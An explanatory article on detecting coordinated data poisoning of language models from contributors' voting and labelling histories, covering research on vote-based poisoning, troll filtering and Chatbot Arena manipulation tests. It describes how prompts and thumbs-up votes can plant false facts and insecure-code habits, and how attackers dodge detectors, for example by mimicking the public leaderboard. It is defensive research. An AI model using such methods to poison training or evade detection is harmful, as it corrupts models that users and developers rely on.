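# Detecting Coordinated Data Poisoning from User Histories and Signs of Collusion

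## How models learn from users' input and how that input is poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker supplies training input, without altering the finished model directly, so that the trained model repeats a false claim, writes unsafe code or misbehaves whenever a certain word appears. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as any adversarial attack on the training of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). It reserves the term "data poisoning" for cases where the attacker alters only the data and the victim does the training.

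Users are an obvious source of such data, because companies now train on much of what users send them. A company can defend itself by inspecting each input on its own. It can also check who sent the input, what else that person has sent, and whether the activity of other accounts suspiciously matches theirs. Detection from user histories and signs of collusion relies on these additional checks.

### The routes from a user to the training set

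Most user input enters late in a chatbot's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes the training process. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Users' feedback on earlier responses can be one of those signals.

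Users influence a model most directly through preference votes, in which they choose the better of two answers or give one answer a thumbs up or down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Although this was not an attack, it is decent evidence that votes from the general public can move a flagship product in a direction its maker did not want.

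Some votes are by-products of ordinary use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a "Love" reaction. Tuning a chatbot against it raised those reactions by 28% in live tests. They list "occasionally adversarial" among the known problems with such feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor infers approval from behaviour. Cursor trains its autocomplete model, which was then handling over 400 million requests a day, on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only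 when *p* exceeds 25%.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through test suites. Five hours leaves little time to investigate a suspicious account. Jain called such frequent retraining unusual in 2025, when most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

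Labels are a slower route, but they give the person who supplies them more control. A label is a judgement or correction attached to an example, such as marking a reply as off-topic or false, or writing the answer the model should have given. According to the mid-2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers rate some chats for quality, accuracy and harm and also suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models' later answers. Paid staff do much of this work across the industry, but members of the public also do some, as they did for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot in 2022.

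Models can also learn from the conversations themselves. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on them unless the user opts out, according to the March 2026 version of its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In 2025, Anthropic gave users of its consumer products the choice of allowing this, as its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* explains. OpenAI warns on its help page about training data that a thumbs up or down may put the whole conversation into training even if the user has opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes its business customers' data by default but makes a similar exception for people who press the feedback button.

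An attacker may be able to poison training through prompts alone, without voting on responses. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* by choosing prompts that drew toxic responses that the reward model still scored highly, or by adding text that steered the output. With such prompts making up 1% of the data, the resulting model's toxicity score as much as doubled when a chosen trigger word appeared.

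Unlike all of these methods, federated learning leaves the raw data with the participant. A server sends the current model to many devices, such as phones whose keyboards predict the next word. Each device trains the model a little on its own data and sends back only an update, the changes to the model's numerical parameters. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to devices with more data, applies the result and starts another round. Keeping the data on the device protects privacy but makes defense harder, because a malicious participant can send any update and the server cannot check the data that supposedly produced it. The server can examine the update itself, the same device's earlier updates and how closely other devices' updates resemble it.

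### Terms

The literature uses several of these words loosely. Here they have fixed meanings:

- A *contributor*, or user, is whoever the trainer credits with a piece of input: an account, a paid rater, a device or a website. Example: the ChatGPT account behind a thumbs up.
- *Poisoned input* is input that someone supplies in order to make the trained model behave wrongly. Example: an upvote for an invented market crash, cast in the hope that the model will later report the crash as news.
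- A *record* is one contributor's stored past inputs, along with any judgements made about them. Example: the 400 votes an account has cast since January, twelve of which a moderator rejected.
- *Sybil accounts* are many accounts that one party secretly controls. Example: one person voting under sixty names.
- *Collusion* is an agreement between separate people, each with a real account, to act together. Example: members of a forum who all decide to vote down any answer that recommends a rival product.
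- A *coordinated attack* is poisoning spread over many accounts towards one aim, through Sybil accounts or collusion. Example: a hundred accounts that each upvote the same false claim once.

Whether input counts as poisoned depends on the user's intent, which a trainer can't observe. Someone who sincerely believes a false rumour may cast the same vote as an attacker. Every detection method therefore has to infer intent from behaviour, and the inference is sometimes wrong.

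In 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant to improve through conversation, on Twitter. Microsoft's apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database, said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a weakness in Tay. The chatbot was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay* report.

A company can check a user's history only if it keeps a record of it. Anthropic keeps submitted feedback for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, but disconnected from the user's account. This protects privacy but makes poisoning harder to detect, because once a training set doesn't record which inputs came from the same person, nobody can check what else that person sent. A company can avoid this problem by replacing the account name with a random code that stays the same across a person's inputs. Whether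 it does so determines which methods it can use to detect bad contributors.

### An attacker with only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested two assumptions that make it reasonable to doubt an ordinary user could do much damage by rating responses thumbs up or thumbs down. The first is that millions of honest votes will outweigh a few bad ones. The second is that training on preferences changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

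The attacker has the same privileges as any customer, choosing what to ask and how to vote. The model writes every word of the answers, so the attacker can't type the false claim directly into the training set. But language models answer with some randomness, so the attacker can ask questions that leave the model about as likely to produce the false claim as a sound answer, and then reward the false one. This balance matters because the attacker can't vote for a claim the model never makes, and if the model always makes it, the vote changes the model little. The researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 only to see whether a much stronger model could be steered into that state, and it produced the false content 43% of the time.

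Training then does the rest. The main experiments used a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single thumbs up or down. Each vote becomes a triple of prompt *x*, answer *y* and vote *f*, with *f* equal to +1 or −1, and training tries to make the following quantity small on average:

1 − σ( *f* · β · [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ] ), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = log( π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) )

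Here π is the probability the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref is the probability a fixed reference copy gives it. The term *z*₀ measures how far the model has drifted from that copy on the prompt as a whole, β is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An upvote pushes the answer's probability up relative to the reference copy, and a downvote pushes it down. The formula doesn't take into account who voted, so a hundred votes from one account have the same effect as one vote each from a hundred strangers.

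In one experiment, the researchers invented an animal, the "wag", and trained a model on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. When the model was then asked to pick the correct statement from two, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97%, so being limited to prompts and votes weakened the attack but did not stop it from working.

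In the experiment that matters most for defenders, the attack promoted fake financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. Before any poisoning, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time. When Hillel and colleagues varied both quantities, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. They suspect this is because the poisoned votes all push the model the same way, while honest votes are mostly about other things and so don't cancel them out. Similarly, Souly and others (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in pre-training were enough for an attack to work across the model sizes tested. Poisoning the votes hardly changed the model's scores on a general-knowledge test, so a routine check for lost ability would have missed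 the attack.

If that holds at commercial scale, dilution is a poor defence, and one patient person could cast the hundred votes needed. But the experiments don't establish that it does. The largest clean set had 10,000 examples, and a result at a ratio of one in a hundred doesn't show what would happen at one in a million. Both models were small, at around 7 billion parameters. The researchers simulated the user activity logs and could not test any private safeguards commercial systems may have.

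The effects also shrink a lot when the model has to answer in its own words. For the invented animals and the fake news, runs with up to 2,000 poisoned examples left the open-ended answers essentially unchanged. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced poisoned answers in 16% of cases, but an attacker who supplies half of all feedback is not very realistic. A second training method, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers, gave 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems generous.

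Insecure code is the exception, and the study's most worrying result. With only 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. The researchers think the likely reason is that the model could already write the unsafe version, so training only had to shift its preference, whereas a new "fact" has to displace what the model had already learned. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate the danger of planted facts, but not of planted habits.

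Examining each vote more closely would not help much. The attacker uses the product as designed, and Hillel and colleagues describe such feedback as "malicious but protocol-compliant". Asking an odd question, getting one of two possible answers and pressing a button is ordinary behavior. A filter may find nothing wrong with the text either, since a headline about falling shares can be false one day and true another. A hundred such votes from one account, all on the same claim and in the same direction, are much harder to explain innocently.

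## Judging an input by its author's other inputs

To use a contributor's record, a company has to decide what it implies about a particular input. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta first worked out how to do this for chatbots in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They divide users into helpers, who label in good faith, and trolls, who mislabel on purpose or through carelessness. Trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly, so a user's other labels are evidence about whether a given label is correct.

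In the experiments, each user supplies short messages and marks each one safe or unsafe. The company wants to train a classifier, which sorts new messages into those two groups. A troll spoils the training data by marking an insult as safe or a harmless remark as unsafe.

### From a record to a decision

If the company knew the true labels, it wouldn't need the users' labels at all. Ju and colleagues use a model's predictions as a substitute for the truth, and they get that model from the same untrusted data:

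1. Split the labelled messages into a few equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train a classifier on the others, and have it predict the labels in the fold it hasn't seen. Repeat this for each fold, so that every message ends up with a prediction.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels. A user's disagreement rate is the share of their labels that conflict with the predictions.
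4. Use the conflicts to decide which data to throw away, and train the final classifier on the rest.

Setting the fold aside matters because a model trained on a wrong label may repeat it, which would make the label look correct. The procedure also needs helpers to outweigh trolls. Otherwise the model learns the trolls' labels, and its predictions conflict with the helpers' labels.

A disagreement rate mixes the user's errors with the model's. If the model's predictions are right 70% of the time, a helper who labels everything correctly still disagrees with about 30% of them, entirely because of the model's errors. A troll who flips 80% of their labels disagrees with the model when exactly one of the label and the prediction is wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. With ten labels each, the helper would have about three disagreements and the troll about six, and chance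 can remove much of that difference.

Ju and colleagues tried three rules that use the record. In the simplest, whole-user removal, the trainer discards everything a user supplied if that user's disagreement rate exceeds a threshold θ.

The second rule also checks individual examples. The trainer discards the users above θ, then removes each remaining example whose label conflicts with the prediction. Because the second step catches some of what the first misses, the trainer can set θ higher.

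The third rule, which they call soft per-user robust removal, gives each example *x* a score and removes those that fall below a cut-off:

score(*x*) = α *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) *g*(the same user's other examples)

Here *f* is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose. If the user marks a message unsafe and the model gives that label a probability of 60%, *f* is 0.6. If the user had marked it safe, *f* would be 0.4. The function *g* is the average of *f* over everything else the user has labelled, and α sets how much weight the example itself gets.

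Suppose two users submit the same message with the same label. The example scores 0.6 on its own, and α is 0.5. If the first user's other examples average 0.2, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the second user's other examples average 0.9, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the trainer would reject the first user's label and accept the second user's.

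At α = 1 the formula uses only the example's own score, and at α = 0 it uses only the user's record. The text of the paper reverses these two cases. The mistake may come from another version of the score. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta's report on the chatbot of that name, describes adding α times the sum of the user's other scores to the example's own score, so α = 0 leaves only the example's own score.

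### The SafetyMix benchmark

To compare the rules, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix from real messages and simulated users. Each run has 200 training messages, about ten from each of roughly twenty users, half of whom are trolls. The researchers kept the training set small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested each classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

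The messages came from Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), who had collected two kinds of offensive text for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They asked paid workers to write offensive messages for the standard kind, and offensive messages that an existing classifier would label safe for the adversarial kind. In hand-checked samples of each kind, 13% of the standard messages contained profanity and none of the adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Dinan and colleagues mention "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

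SafetyMix has seven types of user:

- *Helpers* label standard messages correctly.
- *Standard trolls* flip 80% of their labels on standard messages.
- *Master trolls* do the same with adversarial messages.
- *Lazy trolls* assign a random label 80% of the time, so about half of those labels are right by accident.
- *Safe trolls* mark everything safe.
- *Unsafe trolls* mark everything unsafe.
- *Gaslight trolls* send only adversarial unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

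The table gives the final classifier's error rate when half the users are trolls of one type. The first row is for a run without trolls. The "oracle" is a filter that already knows which data to remove, so its results show roughly how well a perfect detector would do.

| Trolls in the data | No defence | Single examples removed | Whole users removed | Both | Soft score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
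| None (all helpers) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Standard trolls did the most damage. When half the users flipped 80% of their labels, about 40% of all labels were wrong, and an undefended classifier misclassified 31% of the test set. Removing single suspicious examples reduced the error to 19%, and removing whole users reduced it to 23%. Combining the two methods reduced it to 12%, close to the oracle's 8%.

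Removing whole users did worse than ignoring their records altogether, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the rule being too severe. A troll who flips 80% of their labels still gets one in five right, and with only 200 examples to learn from, losing those correct labels hurts the classifier. The rule is also too lenient, because it keeps every wrong label from a troll who stays below θ. Against standard trolls, it caught 69% of the troll examples, about the same as the 68% that the single-example check caught. Together the two checks caught 83%, because whole-user removal discards wrong labels that look plausible one at a time, and the single-example check catches some of the wrong labels from trolls who stay below θ.

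Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best. This is true of the combined rule, which had the lowest error against most types of troll, but whole-user removal never beat the single-example check against any of them. Against lazy trolls, even the combined rule only matched that check, at 8%. The record is therefore useful as an addition to inspecting each input, and a poor replacement for it. (Other ways of treating single examples were no better against standard trolls. Flipping a suspicious label instead of deleting the example gave 23%, and a method that blends each label with the model's own prediction during training gave 24%.)

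Filtering can also raise the error rate when all the users are helpers. Whole-user removal raised it from 4% to 6%, because it mistook some helpers for trolls and discarded good examples. The combined rule raised it to 5%, and the soft score left it at 4%. Each figure is an average of five or ten runs with about twenty users in each, so a one-point difference doesn't mean much. Still, a company that expects few trolls would have some reason to prefer the soft score, even before considering the other harms of treating honest people as attackers.

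These trolls also follow a fixed pattern for each type, and none of them knows about the filter or tries to stay below θ.

### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

Against gaslight trolls, every rule that used the author's record made the classifier worse than no defence. Removing whole users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%.

Part of the reason is that these trolls corrupt the model that is supposed to catch them. They supply half the data, about 100 unsafe messages marked safe. About one in ten messages in the original pool is unsafe, so if the helpers' half has the same proportion, it contains only about ten unsafe messages with the right label. A model trained on this mixture mostly learns to label unsafe text as safe. Its predictions then match the trolls' labels and contradict the helpers' correct labels on unsafe messages. The effect is clear in the single-example check,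 which caught only 12% of the troll examples. Of the examples it removed, 71% were honest.

More strangely, whole-user removal did worse than removing nothing, even though everything it removed came from trolls and it caught 63% of their examples. Removing only poison should help, and removing all of it brings the error down to 5%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the cause is the combination of difficult messages and one-sided labels, which leaves the data with no correctly labelled difficult examples. That explains why the trolls are hard to find, but not why removing most of their data increased the error. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but another possibility is that the method uses just 24 validation examples to choose its threshold and decide when to stop training, and those examples can contain the same false labels.

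This failure is important, though it takes up only one row of the table, because gaslight trolls are the closest match to the vote-poisoning attack that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated. Like a gaslight troll, an attacker who upvotes a fake headline gives one kind of label to text that is hard to judge, on a subject few honest users vote on. A model trained on the surrounding votes has little basis for predicting that the upvote is wrong, so the attacker's disagreement rate may look normal.

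### What Meta did with it

Ju and colleagues also tried the method on conversations from BlenderBot 3, which Meta had opened to adults in the United States. They asked three paid workers whether each of 527 messages that people had sent in 81 conversations was a good response, and took the majority answer. The workers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

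The researchers used an existing safety classifier's score for each message as *f* and the average score of the same user's other messages as *g*. For various values of α, the soft score detected the poor messages with better precision and recall than *f* alone. They did not test the other two rules on this data.

This is good evidence that bad behaviour clusters by person in real use. Shuster and colleagues also found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. But the test was about finding rude or useless messages, and the users hadn't labelled them, so it doesn't show that the method can find people who cast dishonest votes, let alone people who do so carefully.

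Shuster and colleagues wrote that Meta planned to use user-based methods to filter the data for later versions of the chatbot. Meta did so, at least in part, for BlenderBot 3x, a new version trained on the public's conversations and feedback, which Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, based on how many messages in a conversation the safety classifier flagged. That share probably depends a lot on circumstances, because a small trial before the launch and its press coverage had drawn far less hostility. A threshold chosen for one month's users may therefore work poorly the next month.

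They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users to predict whether people would judge a response good or bad. Then they applied whole-user removal, the simplest of the three rules and the weakest on most of SafetyMix. It removed all of a user's votes if they conflicted too often with the held-out predictions. The reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%.

That gain is real but small, and labels from paid workers produced a much larger one. With 22,928 paid labels, about a quarter as many, the reward model reached 88.8%. Adding the filtered public votes to the paid labels brought it to 89.2%. Xu and colleagues don't report the same mixture with unfiltered votes, so it's unclear how much of the 0.4-point increase came from the filter.

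Xu and colleagues also used users' records when they trained the full-sized chatbot. The reward model and a safety classifier marked the bot's past responses as good or bad, and the researchers discarded the ones marked good that came from users who had produced unsafe material in their conversations. Paid workers judged 94.4% of the finished chatbot's responses good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. The training changed in many other ways too, and they didn't test this filter separately.

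Filtering by rudeness assumes that people who are abusive in conversation are also a bad source of training data. Xu and colleagues' figures support this only in part. Paid workers agreed with 91.7% of the thumbs up in standard conversations and 80.9% in adversarial ones. A thumbs up in an adversarial conversation carried little information, because 76.6% of the responses that nobody had rated in those conversations were also good. But when abusive users complained that a response was off-topic, they were about as reliable as anyone else. Workers rated 38.8% of the responses marked off-topic as good in standard conversations, and 35.6% in adversarial ones. A record of one kind of behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to another, and a company that throws out everything from its rudest users will lose some useful corrections.

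### How later work uses records

Few later chatbot studies have treated the user's record as a defence against attack. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a paper on turning users' complaints into corrected responses, assumes users mean well and refers readers to Ju and colleagues on bad actors.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) summarise each user's past conversations into a description of what that person likes, then train the model to suit those tastes. They keep only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, but they don't score anyone's honesty. They judge quality mainly one example at a time, using a reward model to check whether a rewritten response improves on the original. On their test with real users' conversations, learning from users' follow-up messages gained 23.4 points with this check and 2.5 without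 it. Jin and colleagues list harmful feedback among the problems with such data, so the filter may also stop some poisoning, but they never tested it against an attacker.

Other researchers filter data by user for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) takes WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and groups it into user histories by hashed IP address. The researchers remove a user if the same 120-character stretch of text appears in at least eight of their messages, or in five if it also accounts for enough of the text. This removed 5,777 scripted accounts and left 92,557 users. Each repeated message would look ordinary alone, so the script is visible only when a user's messages are grouped. The method needs no model of what a correct message looks like, but an attacker can evade it by rewording.

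*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) responds most directly to Ju and colleagues. Ilagan objects that training a language model several times just to clean the data is expensive, and that consistent trolls could overwhelm the predictions. He instead proposes having several users label the same message and comparing them with each other, a method he borrows from the marking of school essays.

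The comparison uses latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes each message belongs to one of two hidden clusters, A and B, and each user has some probability of marking a message "safe" in each cluster. An algorithm then finds the clusters and probabilities that best fit all the labels. In Ilagan's illustration, one user marks messages in cluster A safe 91% of the time and messages in cluster B unsafe 86% of the time. This user is a helper if A is the safe cluster and a troll if A is the unsafe one. Since the labels alone can't determine which cluster is safe, Ilagan assumes it is the larger one, on the grounds that a decent chatbot produces safe text more than half the time.

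Unlike the rules in SafetyMix, this method excludes no users. A troll who nearly always gives the wrong answer is as informative as a helper, because the trainer can reverse the troll's labels. In simulations with 50 users and 200 messages, Ilagan recovered the true labels accurately when trolls lied consistently, even if they were the majority, but recovered them poorly when most users answered at random. He had too little computing power to test his method against the original, so he supports his claim that it is more robust only by argument.

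The overlap also means more work for users, who each had to label about 20 messages in the simulations, five times what Ilagan estimates the earlier method would have needed. A chatbot normally writes a separate answer for each person, so a company would have to show people responses from strangers' conversations, which raises privacy problems. Overlap is much more practical with paid raters, who can all judge the same responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to preference votes. It alternates between estimating each rater's reliability and estimating the true preferences, then gives more consistent judgements more weight in training. It is designed for honest inconsistency and doesn't address attackers.

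All of these methods are weaker on preference votes, which may have no correct label. Whether a message is an insult usually has a right answer, so a user who disagrees with a good model is probably wrong. But when a user prefers the shorter of two answers, there may be no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual checks on labelling quality don't carry over to preference data because raters really do differ. Even judgements of harm have this problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and that a few bad raters did not account for the inconsistency. A user with a high disagreement rate may therefore be a troll, or someone with unusual taste who has always voted honestly.

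## Testing whether a record could come from an honest user

Preference votes often have no right answer to check them against, but a trainer can still test whether an honest user would be likely to produce the whole record. The trainer assumes the user is honest, calculates how probable their votes would be, and becomes suspicious if that probability is very low.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose the trainer can estimate how likely an honest user is to cast each vote, and how likely an attacker is. For a record of *n* votes, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, these estimates give a likelihood ratio:

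Λ = ∏ P(*x*ᵢ | attacker) / P(*x*ᵢ | honest)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all the votes together. Multiplying them assumes that the votes are independent, that is, that one vote doesn't affect the next.

In this example, a user may be trying to promote a model called T. Honest voters prefer T to its rivals half the time, while an attacker votes for T 95% of the time. The attacker misses the other 5% because the website hides the models' names and T's answers aren't always recognisable. Each vote for T multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each vote against it by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Five straight votes for T bring the ratio to about 25, ten to about 610 and fifteen to about 15,000.

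The trainer's suspicion should also depend on how common attackers are. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, five votes for T give this user a 2% chance of being one. Ten votes raise the chance to 38%, and fifteen raise it to 94%. One vote against T cancels the evidence of three or four votes for it.

Most records are much shorter than that. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, or about 3.5 votes per user. Three votes for T give a ratio of only 7, so the user is still more than 99% likely to be honest. With many users, some honest records will also look suspicious by chance. Among half a million honest people with ten votes on T each, almost 500 would choose T every time.

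The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood-ratio test catches at least as many attackers as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, as long as the probabilities for both honest users and attackers are correct. A trainer can estimate the probabilities for honest users from past votes, but usually has to guess those for attackers. The simplest tests for Chatbot Arena therefore use only the probabilities for honest users.

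### Chatbot Arena and its first test

Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, lets anyone write a prompt and read answers from two models. The site chooses the models and hides their names until the visitor has voted for the better answer. It then uses the votes to rate the models. In the Bradley–Terry model, which it uses for this, the chance that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings *Q*:

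P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ)))

The ratings make up a leaderboard that AI companies watch closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the number of votes at over 3 million.

The votes can also become training data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states that visitors must agree to the public release of their data, and announces a dataset of more than 100,000 votes. The site has since published about 1.7 million past votes, and anyone can train a reward model on such data. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), when Arena tests unreleased models, it also shares conversations with the companies that made them to help improve the models. A dishonest vote could therefore both distort the leaderboard and poison a model. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on the leaderboard, but spotting the dishonest voter is the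 same problem in both cases.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that needs no assumptions about how attackers behave. It compares each of a user's votes with everyone else's past votes on the same two models. The researchers put each pair of models in a fixed order and record a vote as 1 if the user preferred the second model and 0 if the user preferred the first. Each vote then gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the user is honest:

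*p*ᵢ = (1 + number of past votes on the pair at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of past votes on the pair)

To combine the first *j* votes, they use a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

*M*ⱼ = −2 Σ log *p*ᵢ

The less likely a vote is, the more it adds to *M*. The site calculates *M* at five random points in a user's first 100 votes. It flags the user if *M* exceeds a threshold that an honest user's *M* would exceed with probability α/5, where α is the false-alarm rate the site will accept. The site divides α by five because five checks give an honest user five chances to be flagged by mistake. The random timing makes it harder for an attacker to behave well just before a check.

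For example, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b about 81% of the time. If Llama comes second in the fixed order, a vote for it has a p-value of about 0.19 and adds 3.3 to *M*. With α at 0.1, a visitor would have to cast thirteen such votes in a row to pass the threshold. An honest visitor would do this less than once in a billion tries, so the test is very cautious here.

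In other cases, the formula as printed would never flag the user. Fisher's method assumes p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would add 2 to *M* per vote on average, and the threshold rises accordingly. When two models are evenly matched, a vote for the second has a p-value of about 0.5 and adds only 1.4. The attacker promoting T in the earlier example would therefore never reach the threshold, although the likelihood ratio would expose them within about fifteen votes. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing, so someone who always chose the first model would never be flagged either. The test mainly finds people who often vote for the second model when few others do.

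To try out the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 users by hand who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and compared them with 25 ordinary users who had each cast at least 50 votes. With α at 0.1, the test flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were from the anomalous group. Its precision was 93%, which the paper calls a "90% true positive" rate, but its recall was only 52%. The researchers found that the anomalous users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time.

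These results are encouraging for finding people who vote carelessly, but none of the 25 was known to be an attacker. Half the users in the trial were anomalous. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would make nearly nine in ten flagged users ordinary. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on one flagged user out of 25.

Chiang and colleagues call their procedure heuristic and suggest replacing it with a more rigorous sequential test, such as one based on the likelihood ratio. If the probabilities assumed for honest users are correct, an honest user has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching a ratio of 1,000, however often the site checks. The versions of such a test that the researchers tried handled dependence between votes better but caught too few bad users.

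### How many votes an attacker needs

Honest voters often disagree. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students serve as experts and carefully judge a sample of battles (the site's name for its comparisons). Ordinary visitors agreed with each expert 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. An attacker can therefore cast many false votes without looking unusual.

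To promote a model, the attacker has to work out which anonymous answer came from that model. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that did this with over 95% accuracy for most models. They then added false votes to a simulation of the site that included its real past votes. Moving a model to first place took 696 votes from second and 3,127 from fifth. Most one-place moves near the top took between a few hundred and just over a thousand votes, although pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move.

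The attacker would have to start far more battles than they vote in, because the site chooses the models and the target rarely appears. Moving the target from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles, about 66 for every vote. Someone who starts dozens of battles for each vote is easy to notice, even if the votes look normal. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the battles a user starts as well as their votes.

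The researchers told the site's staff about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defenses. The staff weren't aware of any real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and some detection of malicious users, so the simulation shows what an attacker could do after getting past them.

### Comparing a record with simulated honest users

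In section 4.2.3 of their paper, Huang and colleagues describe a test that considers the whole record at once. It assumes that the site knows how often honest users vote for each model, that one such set of probabilities fits every honest user, and that votes are independent. The test statistic is

*T*(*x*) = −2 ln ∏ P(*x*ᵢ | honest)

A high *T* means that the record would be improbable for an honest user. To decide what counts as high, the site simulates many honest records of the same length. It then calculates the share with a *T* at least as large as the real user's:

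*p* = (number of simulated records with *T* ≥ *T*(*x*)) / (number of simulated records)

The site flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are at least as improbable as the user's. Simulation avoids the problem with Fisher's method because the site compares the user's record with records that contain the same kind of votes.

The test caught a naive attacker, who always voted for the target model and voted at random in battles without it. The random votes exposed the attacker because honest users usually prefer the stronger model. An attacker who followed the public leaderboard in those battles easily escaped detection.

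Testing against honest behaviour alone has a basic limitation, because *T* measures how improbable a record is for an honest user but not whether an attack would explain it better. A user who always chose the most popular option would look less suspicious than a typical honest voter. If all the options were equally popular, every record of the same length would have the same *T*, including one with a hundred votes for a single model.

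A likelihood ratio avoids this, but the site needs some idea of what the attacker will do. Huang and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the published ratings to influence the attacker's behaviour. The site keeps the true ratings private and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how someone would vote under the true ratings and under the noisy ones. An attacker who follows the public leaderboard to look honest will vote according to the noisy ratings, while an honest user will vote according to the quality of the answers.

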